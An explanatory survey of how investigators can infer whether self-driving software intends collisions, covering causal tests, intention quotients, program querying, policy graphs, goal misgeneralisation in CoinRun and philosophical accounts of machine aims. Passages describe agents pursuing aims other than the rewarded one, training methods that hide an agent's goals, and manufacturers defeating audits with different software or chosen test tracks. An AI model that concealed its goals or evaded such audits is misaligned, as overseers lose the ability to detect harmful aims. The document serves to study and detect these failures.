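In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend including the default action among the alternatives, and sometimes also the action that society regards as moral. When a pedestrian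 is in the lane at a crosswalk, yielding clearly qualifies as both.

A badly chosen comparison set could hide intention under either definition. Suppose the clear-path car can aim slightly left or slightly right, with the same chance of a collision. If it goes left and the set includes going right, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition finds no intention, because an equally good alternative exists before any outcome is guaranteed. Ward and colleagues' definition requires only one alternative that passes the test, so the collision still counts as intended if the set also includes yielding. If the set contains only going right, their definition misses the intention too.

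The test can also apply to the engineers' choice of metric. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but assesses intention at the level of design, by looking at the reason for a system's architecture. In the crosswalk example, even if the collisions had been guaranteed, engineers who chose the clear-path metric to stop the car from freezing wouldn't have found another metric just as good. They therefore didn't intend the collisions, although their car does intend them.

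### What the car believes

In the first form of the test, the model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. Both groups discuss a well-known case about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

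Similarly, the clear-path car might mistake a crouching person for a cardboard box and push the supposed box aside. Under the test, the car intends to hit a box. That seems to describe the software correctly, but it means a car with poor perception can intend less harm than one with good perception. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow blame to be judged by the probabilities the agent should have had, such as those of a sober driver. The test for intention has no such correction, so a manufacturer can't show that a car was safe by showing that it didn't intend harm.

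Some software may have no model to examine. *Model-free* reinforcement learning adjusts a policy without learning to predict what each action will do. A common legal definition of intent requires an agent to believe that its action might bring about the result. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers whether a model-free agent can hold such a belief, and concedes that saying so may stretch the idea of belief too far. The behavioural form avoids this problem because it does not refer to beliefs, but its agreement with the first form depends on robust optimality.

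An observer also can't reliably work out an agent's internal model from its ordinary behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both. Some patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Under one possible internal model, the first treatment now scores 0.2 and the second 0.8. Under another, which fits the earlier records equally well, the first scores 0.8 and the second 0.4. Nobody could tell from the records which treatment the AI would choose. For the same reason, a tester can't deduce from a log of normal driving what a car would do if a collision were guaranteed, and has to change the scene and watch how the car responds.

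### When the test changes more than the result

Changing the scene has its own difficulties. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate instructions for making C-4, an explosive, from French into English, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Because guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, a simple reading of the test implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

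They offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user mentioned it, in which case it had never intended to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have understood all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user. The behaviour is the same under both explanations, so the test can't decide between them.

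A tester at the crosswalk could make the same mistake. Suppose the tester guarantees the collision by having another vehicle knock the pedestrian down just before the car arrives. The car that saves seconds detects someone lying in the road, predicts that its way is blocked, and stops. It is responding to new information about the road, but the change in behaviour would seem to show that it had intended to hit the pedestrian. A fair test would hide the guaranteed collision from the car until it had chosen a manoeuvre. But driving software chooses its manoeuvre only from what it detects or predicts, so the tester would have to edit the software's predictions directly. That requires the kind of access that the behavioural form was meant to avoid.

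## Inferring intention from how the car drives

A tester who can't edit a car's predictions can still compare what the car does with everything else it could have done. Cano Córdoba and colleagues' method makes this comparison using the car's policy and a model of the road, without needing the car's score or beliefs. If the car keeps choosing manoeuvres that make a collision nearly as likely as possible, they count this as evidence that it intends the collision.

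### The intention quotient

The model of the road is a *Markov decision process*, which has three parts. The first is a list of the scene's possible states, each specifying where the car and the pedestrian are, how fast the car is going, and how slippery the road is. The second is a list of actions the car can take. The third is the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. Only the car makes choices in this model, so whatever the pedestrian does is treated as chance.

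The researchers mark some states as collisions. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of eventually reaching one of them from any given state. It does so for the car's own policy, for the policy that makes a collision most likely, and for the policy that makes it least likely. The *scope of agency* σ is the gap between the highest and lowest chance:

σ = P_max − P_min

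The *intention quotient* ρ measures how far up that gap the car's own policy lies:

ρ = (P_car − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

At the crosswalk, the lowest chance of a collision is 0 and the highest is 0.30, so the quotient is 0 for yielding, 0.02/0.30 = 0.07 for proceeding and 1 for aiming. A car that never moves never hits anyone, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude from the comparison any policy that stops the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

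If a car knew everything and optimised perfectly, only a quotient of 1 would fit an intention to collide. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, explains why real software falls short of that. Training may stop too early, the car may be balancing several goals, or the model it trained on may differ slightly from the real road. The thresholds therefore allow some slack, with a quotient of at least 0.75 counting as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. Neither counts unless the scope of agency is at least 0.5, because a car's choice reveals little about its intention when it could hardly have changed the outcome. The crosswalk has a scope of only 0.30, so a single encounter there would not be evidence either way, even if the car intended to collide.

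A real collision spans several seconds and many states. The quotient for the whole sequence, or *trace*, is the average of the states' quotients, weighted by scope of agency. Suppose a car has a quotient of 0.9 early on, when the scope is 0.60, and then brakes on ice at the last moment, when its quotient is 0.1 but the scope is only 0.05. The weighted average is (0.60 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1)/0.65 = 0.84, so the late braking barely lowers the average.

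### The crosswalk experiment

The simulated road was 60 metres long, with a slippery stretch and a parked truck. The car could brake, accelerate or coast, and its top speed was 5 metres per second. Cano Córdoba had programmed it by hand to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it could. On the recorded collision, the car had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of agency of 0.18. Both figures were below the thresholds, so the recording alone did not support a conclusion.

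When this happens, the method adds counterfactual scenarios, altered versions of the recorded one. The researchers varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. They added five altered traces at a time and averaged the results until they had enough evidence or 100 traces. With 21 traces, the hunting car's average scope reached 0.50 and its quotient 0.84, averaged over five runs. The calculation took a little over five minutes on an ordinary computer.

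They then compared it with a reckless car that ignored the pedestrian's position and a cautious car.

| Car | Traces examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | undecided |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

The thesis proves that the quotient for avoiding an event is 1 minus the quotient for reaching it, so the cautious car scores 0.86 for avoiding the pedestrian.

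The findings match how the researchers designed the cars. This is encouraging but a weak test, because the same people chose the cars, the scene and the thresholds. According to the thesis, a more thorough validation would compare the quotients with people's judgements of the cars' intentions.

The definition of a collision is also loose. As printed, it covers any state in which the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* within 5 metres across it, so a car 40 metres away would count as having hit a pedestrian standing in its lane. Nearly every crossing would then count as a collision whatever the car did, and the scope of agency would be close to zero. The measured scopes of 0.50 and above suggest that the software required both conditions. Even so, a car that stopped 4 metres short of the pedestrian would count as having hit them. Because the target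 is a proxy for contact, a car that tends to pass close to people but never touches them could have a high quotient.

### A car in a hurry

Now suppose the pedestrian at the crosswalk moves slowly and usually can't get out of the way. The chance of a collision is 0 if the car yields, 0.56 if it proceeds and 0.60 if it aims. The manoeuvres save the same number of seconds as before, so the car that optimises seconds saved still proceeds. Its quotient is 0.56/0.60 = 0.93 and the scope of agency is 0.60. Both figures pass the thresholds, so by this method there is evidence of intention. By the causal test, however, the car doesn't intend the collision, because the collision still adds nothing to its score.

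This result comes from the allowance for imperfect software. A car that optimised perfectly for collisions would steer at pedestrians, so the strict standard, which requires perfect optimisation, would clear a car that was only hurrying. It would also clear a car that optimised for collisions but whose training had stopped slightly too early. In this scene, a quotient of 0.93 is consistent with either car.

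The thesis also defines a car as *committed* to a collision if, from some point on, its quotient stays high for as long as a collision is possible but not certain. The car in a hurry could easily meet this definition too, because it stays on its path all the way to the crosswalk.

It would help to test the car in a *separating scenario*, where maximising the metric and maximising collisions call for different actions with clearly different results. Suppose the slow pedestrian is standing on a traffic island beside the lane. Proceeding now never hits anyone, while aiming at the pedestrian hits them with probability 0.60. The car that optimises seconds saved drives past, so its quotient is 0. The two scenes have the same scope of agency, so its average falls to (0.93 + 0)/2 = 0.47, which leaves its intention undecided. A car that maximises bumper contacts aims both times and keeps an average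 of 1.

The finding for the car in a hurry depends on the mix of scenes, even though its software stays the same. If more than about 80 per cent of the scenes resemble the first, the car's average is above 0.75 and it appears to intend collisions. If fewer than about 27 per cent do, its average is below 0.25 and it appears not to.

The traffic island also fails to distinguish the car in a hurry from the car that optimises for a clear path. The clear-path car aims at the slow pedestrian in its lane but drives past the island, where its path is already clear. Its average over the two scenes is 0.50. Adding the original crosswalk distinguishes the two cars.

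| Scene | Scope of agency | Seconds saved | Clear path | Bumper contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pedestrian in the lane | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow pedestrian on a traffic island | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Original crosswalk | 0.30 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1 |

The averages don't settle whether either of the first two cars intends the harm. Scene by scene, all three cars drive differently because a collision plays a different part in each car's score, but these differences are lost in the averages.

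The thesis suggests that recklessness appears as a middling quotient, especially in counterfactual scenes. In these three scenes, the hurried car's quotient is never middling: it is close to 1 where driving straight on is nearly as dangerous as aiming at the pedestrian, and close to 0 where it isn't.

An investigator may have to think of the traffic island without help from the software. The automatic procedure in the thesis keeps the recorded movements of the car and the pedestrian, changes the surroundings, and discards any altered trace that can't end in a collision. If the recorded car drove straight on and hit someone, the procedure discards any scene in which driving straight on is harmless. The remaining scenes still varied enough to leave the researchers' reckless car at 0.53. The researchers also let a human expert propose scenes, using questions such as what the car would have done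 if the pedestrian had been visible earlier.

### When behaviour can separate two goals

For a car that optimises perfectly, a scene is certain to separate a metric *M* from collisions *C* if no action is best for both:

{actions with the highest expected *M*} ∩ {actions with the highest chance of *C*} = ∅

If some action is best for both, the car may choose it, and the observer learns nothing. With the slow pedestrian in the lane, no action is best for both, because proceeding is best for saving time and aiming is best for collisions. But the two actions are so close in their chance of a collision that the difference falls within the quotient's slack. With the thresholds above, the action that is best for the metric needs a quotient below 0.75 to avoid a mistaken finding of intention, and 0.25 or less to produce evidence against intention.

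Sometimes no such scene exists among the places a car has been, and more driving of the same kind won't help. This is a known problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward function that could explain it. Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states that two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂), where *f* is the process that turns a reward function into the policy an observer sees.

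Even if we know all of a car's best policies, we may not know how it ranks the others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in every decision problem except the very simplest, some reward functions agree on which policies are best but rank the rest differently. In the original crosswalk example, a car that scores only seconds saved and one that also loses 100 seconds per collision both proceed, so they look the same. But the first prefers aiming at the pedestrian to yielding, while the second strongly prefers to yield.

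A tester could distinguish a car that aims to hit the pedestrian from one that aims only to get through the crosswalk by blocking the way through. On a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian, the tester could, for instance, park a van across the car's straight path through the crosswalk and leave the way to the dummy open. The first car would drive at the dummy, and the second would stop.

Researchers in *goal recognition design* study such changes to an environment. They measure worst case distinctiveness, which *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines as the largest number of opening steps that plans for two different goals can share. The lower it is, the sooner an observer can tell which goal an agent has. It is 0 in a grid used by *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024), because the shortest routes to the two goals separate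 at the first move. Designers can lower worst case distinctiveness by blocking squares or, in that study, by opening blocked ones.

A test track with the dummy directly between the car and the exit is badly designed by this measure, because a car rushing to the exit and a car trying to hit the dummy would drive identically until they reached it. If the dummy were down a side street, their routes would differ at the first turning. The same research covers *goal privacy*, where the designer changes the environment to make goals harder to recognise. A manufacturer that chose its own test track could therefore make a bad objective hard to spot. *Towards Responsible AI* adds that some reinforcement-learning methods train agents to hide their goals, which could mislead anyone who infers a reward function from their behaviour.

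### Faulty cars that behave like hostile ones

In his thesis, Cano Córdoba responds to the worry that a car may appear to intend something it doesn't. For example, a car whose camera confuses 30 and 80 on speed-limit signs might accelerate to 80 in a 30 km/h zone. The method would find evidence of intentional speeding there, although inspecting the car's beliefs would show that it was trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba accepts this as an inherent limitation, but argues that the finding is still useful because the speeding is systematic and, for other road users, "functionally equivalent" to intentional speeding.

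This is convincing for people who live in a 30 km/h zone, because they face the same danger from either car. A regulator deciding whether to allow the car on their street doesn't need to know which kind it is.

The faulty car and a car that intends to speed drive the same way only inside the zone. On a road with a limit of 50, the faulty car drives at 50, while the other goes faster. On a road with a limit of 80, the faulty car may drive at only 30. An engineer who believed the faulty car intended to speed might change its objective and leave the camera alone, and the car would keep speeding in the same places.

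The car in a hurry hits 56 of every 100 slow pedestrians in its lane, and the contact counter hits 60. Anyone crossing there has good reason to treat the two cars alike. At the traffic island, however, the car in a hurry hits nobody, while the contact counter still hits 60. Functional equivalence therefore can't support a finding of intention based only on the first scene. The argument would be much stronger if the two cars behaved alike in every scene they might meet, but then no scenario would distinguish them.

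### Questioning the program

Judson and colleagues' tool, soid, lets an investigator look for separating scenarios by questioning the car's program, which they compare to cross-examining a witness. Soid needs the program that made the decision and a log of what the car perceived. It doesn't need a model of how pedestrians or other cars behave, because the questions are only about what the car would decide, not what would happen next.

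The investigator picks a critical moment from the log, such as the instant the car entered an intersection. The log might record another car's position as 1.376 and its turn signal as "right". The investigator then changes one of these values or replaces it with a range and asks whether the car would still have moved.

To answer the question, soid uses *symbolic execution*, which runs the program with symbols in place of some of the numbers and records the conditions under which it takes each path. This turns the decision into a logical formula. A program called a solver then checks whether the car would move in every case the question covers. If not, the solver returns a case in which the car doesn't move. Unlike a simulation, which tries only some of the cases, this check covers all of them.

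The researchers applied the tool to the standard, impatient and pathological cars, whose different reward functions had led to the same crash at an intersection. They proposed two questions to tell the cars apart. The first was whether a different turn signal on the other car could have made this car stay put. The second was whether this car would have waited, perhaps to bait the other car into crossing its path, if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling. They expected the answers to be yes and no for the standard car, no and no for the impatient one, and no and yes for the pathological one.

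In the experiment itself, they replaced the second question with a broader one about a range of positions for the other car.

| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car move in the recorded scene? | yes | yes | yes | about 4 seconds |
| Would it have moved whatever the other car signalled? | no | yes | yes | about 8 seconds |
| Would it also have moved wherever the other car was within the range? | no | yes | no | 166 to 220 seconds |

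The answers to the last two questions separate all three cars. They don't show that the pathological car was baiting anyone, because the standard car also stayed put in some of the positions. The reward function does explain the pathological car's behaviour, because it gave the car 10 points for waiting at the entrance to an empty intersection while other cars were waiting to enter, and took away 10 if it moved. An investigator who couldn't see the reward function would have to ask further questions, guided by the examples the solver returned.

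The impatient car moved in every case, whatever the other car's signal or position, as one would expect if a collision were a side effect with no penalty. The pathological car's behaviour did depend on where the other car was, as one would expect if collisions affected its score. But so did the standard car's, because it was trying to avoid collisions. Sensitivity to the other car is therefore not enough to show intent. The investigator also has to find out whether the car uses what it perceives to cause a collision or to prevent one.

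Asking about a range of positions raised the number of paths through the program from 3 to 19 and took about 20 to 30 times as long. Most of the extra time went on symbolic execution. Adding a third car that didn't affect the decision roughly doubled the time without changing the number of paths. It made little difference whether the investigator asked if the car would always move or would ever stay put.

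These programs are small compared with real driving software. The three cars learned through Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, and the tool doesn't yet support deep neural networks. It also assumes that the program never makes random choices, and that the log and the program are the ones the car used on the road. A manufacturer could defeat the tool by handing over different software.

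Examining the program covers bugs as well as the learned part. Judson and colleagues also tested a program that classified people's health risks. It was written for metric measurements but received pounds and inches, so it misclassified some people even though the classifier was correct. The tool found that the program would have classified one of them as high risk given a different body weight.

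The log can also reveal the fault in the car that misreads speed signs. If the car records the sign as 80, the investigator can change that entry to 30 and check what the car would do. The faulty car would slow down, whereas a car that intends to speed would not. This works only if the misreading happens before the car writes its log.

Judson and colleagues treat intention as an account, which an investigator works out afterwards, of what the car's behaviour is consistent with. They don't claim to find a mental state inside the program. They argue that trials treat people in much the same way, since nobody can replay a person's thoughts in court. On this view, a finding about a car can be only as good as the questions the investigator asks before deciding to stop.

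### Reading goals from recorded drives

An observer without access to the program or a model of the road may have only recordings. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) analyses 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, without using the vehicle's internal software.

They first reduced each moment to eleven facts, such as whether the vehicle was going fast or slowly and whether a pedestrian was in front of it. They then built a *policy graph*, in which each point is one combination of these facts and each arrow is an action, labelled with how often it led from one combination to another.

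The researchers also listed possible "desires", each defined by a set of situations and the actions that would satisfy it in them. For example, the desire to let a pedestrian cross is satisfied by braking or stopping when a crosswalk and a pedestrian are ahead. The vehicle's *intention value* for a desire is the total probability of all paths through the graph from its current situation to the desire's fulfilment. The researchers attribute the intention to the vehicle if this value is at least 0.5.

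By this measure, the vehicle had at least one of the listed intentions 75.7 per cent of the time, and it fulfilled them with a probability of 92 per cent. Its most common intention was to keep to its lane. It intended to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk only 1 per cent of the time, and did so in 83.6 per cent of those cases. The researchers think that in some of the remaining cases it may have steered round people or passed those who weren't in its lane.

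Their list also includes unsafe desires, which the vehicle had 6.2 per cent of the time. One of these is ignoring pedestrians, defined as doing anything except braking at medium or high speed when the front camera detects somebody on the drivable part of the road. When the vehicle had this intention, it fulfilled it 85.5 per cent of the time. The definition also includes driving past someone on the far side of a wide road, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

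People easily read purposes into such results. According to *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which introduced the method, people attribute intentions to an agent as long as its actions aren't entirely random and they can see a purpose that would explain its behaviour.

An intention value is a forecast of what the vehicle will do. If hitting a pedestrian were added to the list of desires, the car in a hurry would count as intending a collision when the slow pedestrian is in the lane, because its chance of one is 0.56, which is above 0.5. The contact counter at the original crosswalk would count as not intending a collision, even though it aims at the pedestrian, because its chance of one is only 0.30. By the causal test, both classifications are wrong. The intention quotient classifies the contact counter correctly, because it compares the car's 0.30 with the highest chance any policy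 could achieve, but it still counts the car in a hurry as intending a collision.

Gaps in the data can also look like changes of intention. At night, the vehicle never showed an intention either to approach a stop sign properly or to ignore one. Montese and colleagues suggest that its vision may have been poor, that the labels may have been wrong, or that there may have been no stop signs on the night drives. The dataset's map doesn't record the colour of traffic lights, so they treated every light as red. In one scene, the vehicle seemed to form the intention to change lanes later than it really did, because a lane marking was missing from the map.

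The method also can't find a desire that isn't on its list. In the same scene, another vehicle cut in and the recorded vehicle braked. The best explanation in the graph was that braking had a 0.2 chance of increasing the vehicle's intention to move into the left-hand lane, by only 0.008. The vehicle had almost certainly braked to avoid a crash, but avoiding obstacles wasn't one of the listed desires.

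## Whether a trained driving policy has aims of its own

The earlier sections mostly assumed that a car pursues the metric its engineers chose. That is reasonable if the software calculates the metric while the car is moving. But engineers can also use a metric only during training, then install a policy that turns camera images into steering and braking without calculating the metric. Such a policy may have a different aim from the one its engineers rewarded, or no aim at all.

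### Where the score is while the car drives

The simplest kind of planner lists several possible paths, predicts the results of each, scores them with an explicit formula and takes the path with the best score. If the car that saves seconds works this way, its computer holds both the 6 for proceeding and the 0 for yielding when it chooses. An engineer could read them, or change one and see whether the manoeuvre changed.

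A learned policy needn't contain either number. During training, each reward of 6 adjusted the policy's weights so that it became more likely to proceed in similar scenes. After training, the engineers no longer need the reward function, and the car proceeds because of the adjusted weights.

Some systems combine the two designs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that works from one front camera, the car's last four seconds of motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It generates 50 possible paths for the next five seconds, scores each one and picks the path with the lowest score. The score is a learned estimate of how far a path is from the one the human driver took in the recording. It has no term for time or collisions, so the planner avoids pedestrians only as far as it has learned to copy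 drivers who avoided them.

In *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), Motzkus and Bernhard studied similar planners that also estimate each path's progress, its risk of collision and whether it obeys traffic lights. With these planners, an engineer can check whether a predicted collision makes a path's score better or worse.

### Reward as a training signal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become what a policy pursues. Suppose somebody presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no particular reason to press it, because training strengthened no tendencies involving the button.

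Training keeps the policies that earn the most reward, but Turner argues that these need not be policies that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, a policy that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people mostly care about other things.

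Some learning algorithms have been proven to end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in the real world, because a robot that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. This objection is weaker for driving software, because a simulated car can crash any number of times.

Turner's argument covers training that adjusts a policy directly, without a model of the world. It is disputed even in that case. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the question. If software plans by predicting rewards and choosing the action with the highest, reward is clearly its target.

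*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes success metrics, which guide learning, from target states, which guide action. Once a system stops learning, only its target states affect what it does. But if a manufacturer retrains its fleet every month on seconds saved, that metric continues to shape how the cars drive, even if no car calculates it.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

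This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. It differs from specification gaming because the reward function was correct. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so.

In another of their games, an agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing. It collected keys as if they were a goal in themselves and not just a means of opening chests.

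Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere.

A success rate alone may not show whether an agent was trying to succeed. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the standard agent may only have been better at avoiding lava and monsters. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Collision counts have the same weakness, because a car that ignores pedestrians will hit some of them without aiming at any.

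Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural form of their causal test to these results. The agent trained in the standard way still ran to the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it. Guaranteeing that it would get the coin didn't change its behaviour, so by this test it hadn't intended to get it. The agent with more varied training did change its behaviour, so by the same test it had intended to get it. Ward and colleagues concede that they couldn't check every combination of reasons, so they showed only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own for the first agent's behaviour.

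That agent may not even have had a concept of a coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the internal state of an agent trained on CoinRun doesn't represent the coin at all.

### What a car rewarded for saving time might learn

Suppose engineers reward a policy for each second it saves and train it on simulated crosswalks where driving straight on is always quickest. Saving time and driving straight then earn the same reward, so the policy might acquire either aim. If it learns to drive straight, it will harmlessly ignore a detour that would be quicker.

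The policy could also learn a worse aim than the one its engineers rewarded. If the simulator contains many narrow alleys where the car saves time by driving at people and knocking them aside, the policy might learn to drive at people wherever they are, just as the other agent learned to collect keys. It would then steer at a pedestrian on a wide road, even though this takes two seconds longer.

| Metric in training | What went with it in training | Aim the policy might acquire | Behaviour in a new scene |
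|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds saved | the straight path | drive straight | ignores a quicker detour |
| Seconds saved | hitting people in alleys | hit people | aims at a pedestrian on a wide road |
| Chance that the path clears | hitting people in the lane | hit people | mounts the kerb, though its lane is empty |
| Bumper contacts | pedestrians always in the middle of the crosswalk | drive over the middle | misses a pedestrian at the edge |

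Langosco and colleagues expect that when a policy learns the wrong aim, that aim will be easier to learn than the rewarded one, because it uses simpler features or because the policy has more chances to pursue it. Driving straight is much simpler than recognising people and steering at them, so the first row of the table is more plausible than the second.

Training a policy in more varied conditions brings its aim closer to its metric, which is an improvement only if the metric is worth pursuing. For example, if the engineers moved the simulated pedestrians around, the policy rewarded for contacts would learn to hit people wherever they stood.

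The earlier verdicts inferred a car's aim from its metric, so for a learned policy they are only guesses. A car might intend to hit people even though it was rewarded for saving time, or have no such intention despite being rewarded for contacts.

### When behaviour counts as pursuing a goal

A policy might also have no aim. Langosco and colleagues distinguish *agents*, which pursue goals, from *devices*, which simply respond to situations in fixed ways. They compare how well each description predicts a record of behaviour τ:

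p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is how plausible each goal or device seemed beforehand. The policy counts as goal-directed if the first number is larger.

Suppose a tester watches a car in ten different scenes, with three possible manoeuvres in each. If every fixed set of responses is equally plausible, the probability of the ten observed choices under the device description is 1/3¹⁰, or about 0.00002. Suppose also that there are 100 equally plausible goals, and that under one of them, hitting the pedestrian, each observed choice has a probability of 0.9. The probability of all ten choices under the agent description is then at least 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0035, roughly 200 times higher.

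If the car drove straight on in all ten scenes, the rule "always drive straight" would predict the record perfectly. If the tester had given that rule a prior plausibility of 0.01, the device description would give the record a probability of at least 0.01. Saving time, as one of the 100 goals, might again contribute only 0.0035. The verdict therefore depends on the tester's prior plausibilities as well as on how the car drove.

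### Whose aims are they?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict what something will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called the last of these the *intentional stance*. People playing against a chess computer use it when they ask which move would be best for the computer, instead of tracing its circuits. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail this way has beliefs and desires.

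On this account, a learned policy can have desires even though it contains no score. Ascribing a desire for an empty lane to the clear-path car lets us predict that it will dim its headlights, reject a harmless swerve and follow a pedestrian who steps sideways. The CoinRun agent likewise had a desire to reach the end of the level, regardless of what its designers rewarded.

Other philosophers, notably John Searle, hold that a machine's states are about something only because people use them that way, just as ink marks mean something only to people who read and write. This is called *derived intentionality*. On this view, the crosswalk cars would have no aims beyond those of their designers and users. Judson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that automated decision-makers would probably remain "fancy toasters" for the foreseeable future, proxies for the agency of whoever was accountable for them.

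CoinRun is a hard case for this view. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but it ran past the coin, still dodging enemies skilfully on its way to the wrong place. A defender can call that a malfunction, since a toaster that burns bread isn't aiming to burn it. But calling it a malfunction doesn't explain the skilful dodging or help us predict where the agent would go next.

In reply to the derived view, Dennett argued that people's aims are derived too. He imagined somebody moving a drinks machine built to accept American quarters to Panama, where a local coin sets off the same internal state. Whether the machine has made a mistake or done its job by accepting the coin depends on what its owners want from it. Dennett argued that natural selection similarly gave human mental states their functions. If he is right, the fact that engineers built a car for their own purposes doesn't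 rule out its having aims.

Judson and colleagues avoid the question by taking what they call a functionalist view, which treats intention as an investigator's account of a car's behaviour. On this view, how the software reaches its decisions matters only because it affects how well investigators can query it. If the evidence points to purposeful harm, investigators can find that the company responsible released a car that behaved as if it were trying to hurt people.

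*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* argues that policies trained without a model of the world can have intentions of their own. It compares them to System 1, the fast and effortless thinking behind habits, although it warns that psychologists dispute the division of the mind into two systems. An experienced driver brakes at a red light without deliberating, and most people would still call the braking intentional. But Schlosser, the philosopher the paper relies on for this point, counts such an action as intentional only if the person formed a conscious intention at some stage. A policy may never have had any conscious intention, unlike a driver, who made a deliberate effort to learn to brake at red lights.

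The paper also offers a test that doesn't require planning. On one definition, an agent intends the effects whose absence would make its action a failure. Many learning systems have a *value function*, an estimate of future reward, so an observer could look for something like disappointment, a drop in that estimate when an effect doesn't occur. When a car aims at a pedestrian who then jumps aside, the clear-path car's expected score falls from 0.65 to 0.50, and the contact counter's falls from 0.30 to 0. The expected saving for the car that saves seconds is still six seconds.

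These results agree with the causal test, but the value function may not reflect the aim that steers the car. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of their CoinRun agent that estimated value had learned a different goal from the part that chose its actions. The value function's estimate could likewise drop when the car misses something it was never steering towards.

The paper concludes that a model-free policy may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment it was trained in. A manufacturer that deletes its simulator after training would therefore destroy part of the evidence of what its cars intend.

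### A car with no concept of a pedestrian

Suppose the clear-path policy steers at anything upright that blocks the lane, and nothing inside it distinguishes people from wheelie bins. On Dennett's account, it desires to knock obstacles aside, and adding a desire to hit people would not improve any prediction. A functionalist investigator could replace the pedestrian with a bin, and the car would still steer at it. This would be evidence against an aim specific to people, though it would also show that the car takes no account of whether somebody is there.

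On the derived view, the concepts that matter are the engineers'. They know that obstacles in a crosswalk are often people, so their intentions determine the answer even if the software can't tell people from other obstacles. On the habit view, the answer depends on what earned the policy its reward in training. If nearly all the reward came from hitting simulated pedestrians, the policy arguably has a habit of hitting people, even though it has no concept of a person. The same policy would instead have a habit of hitting bins if that was where the reward came from.

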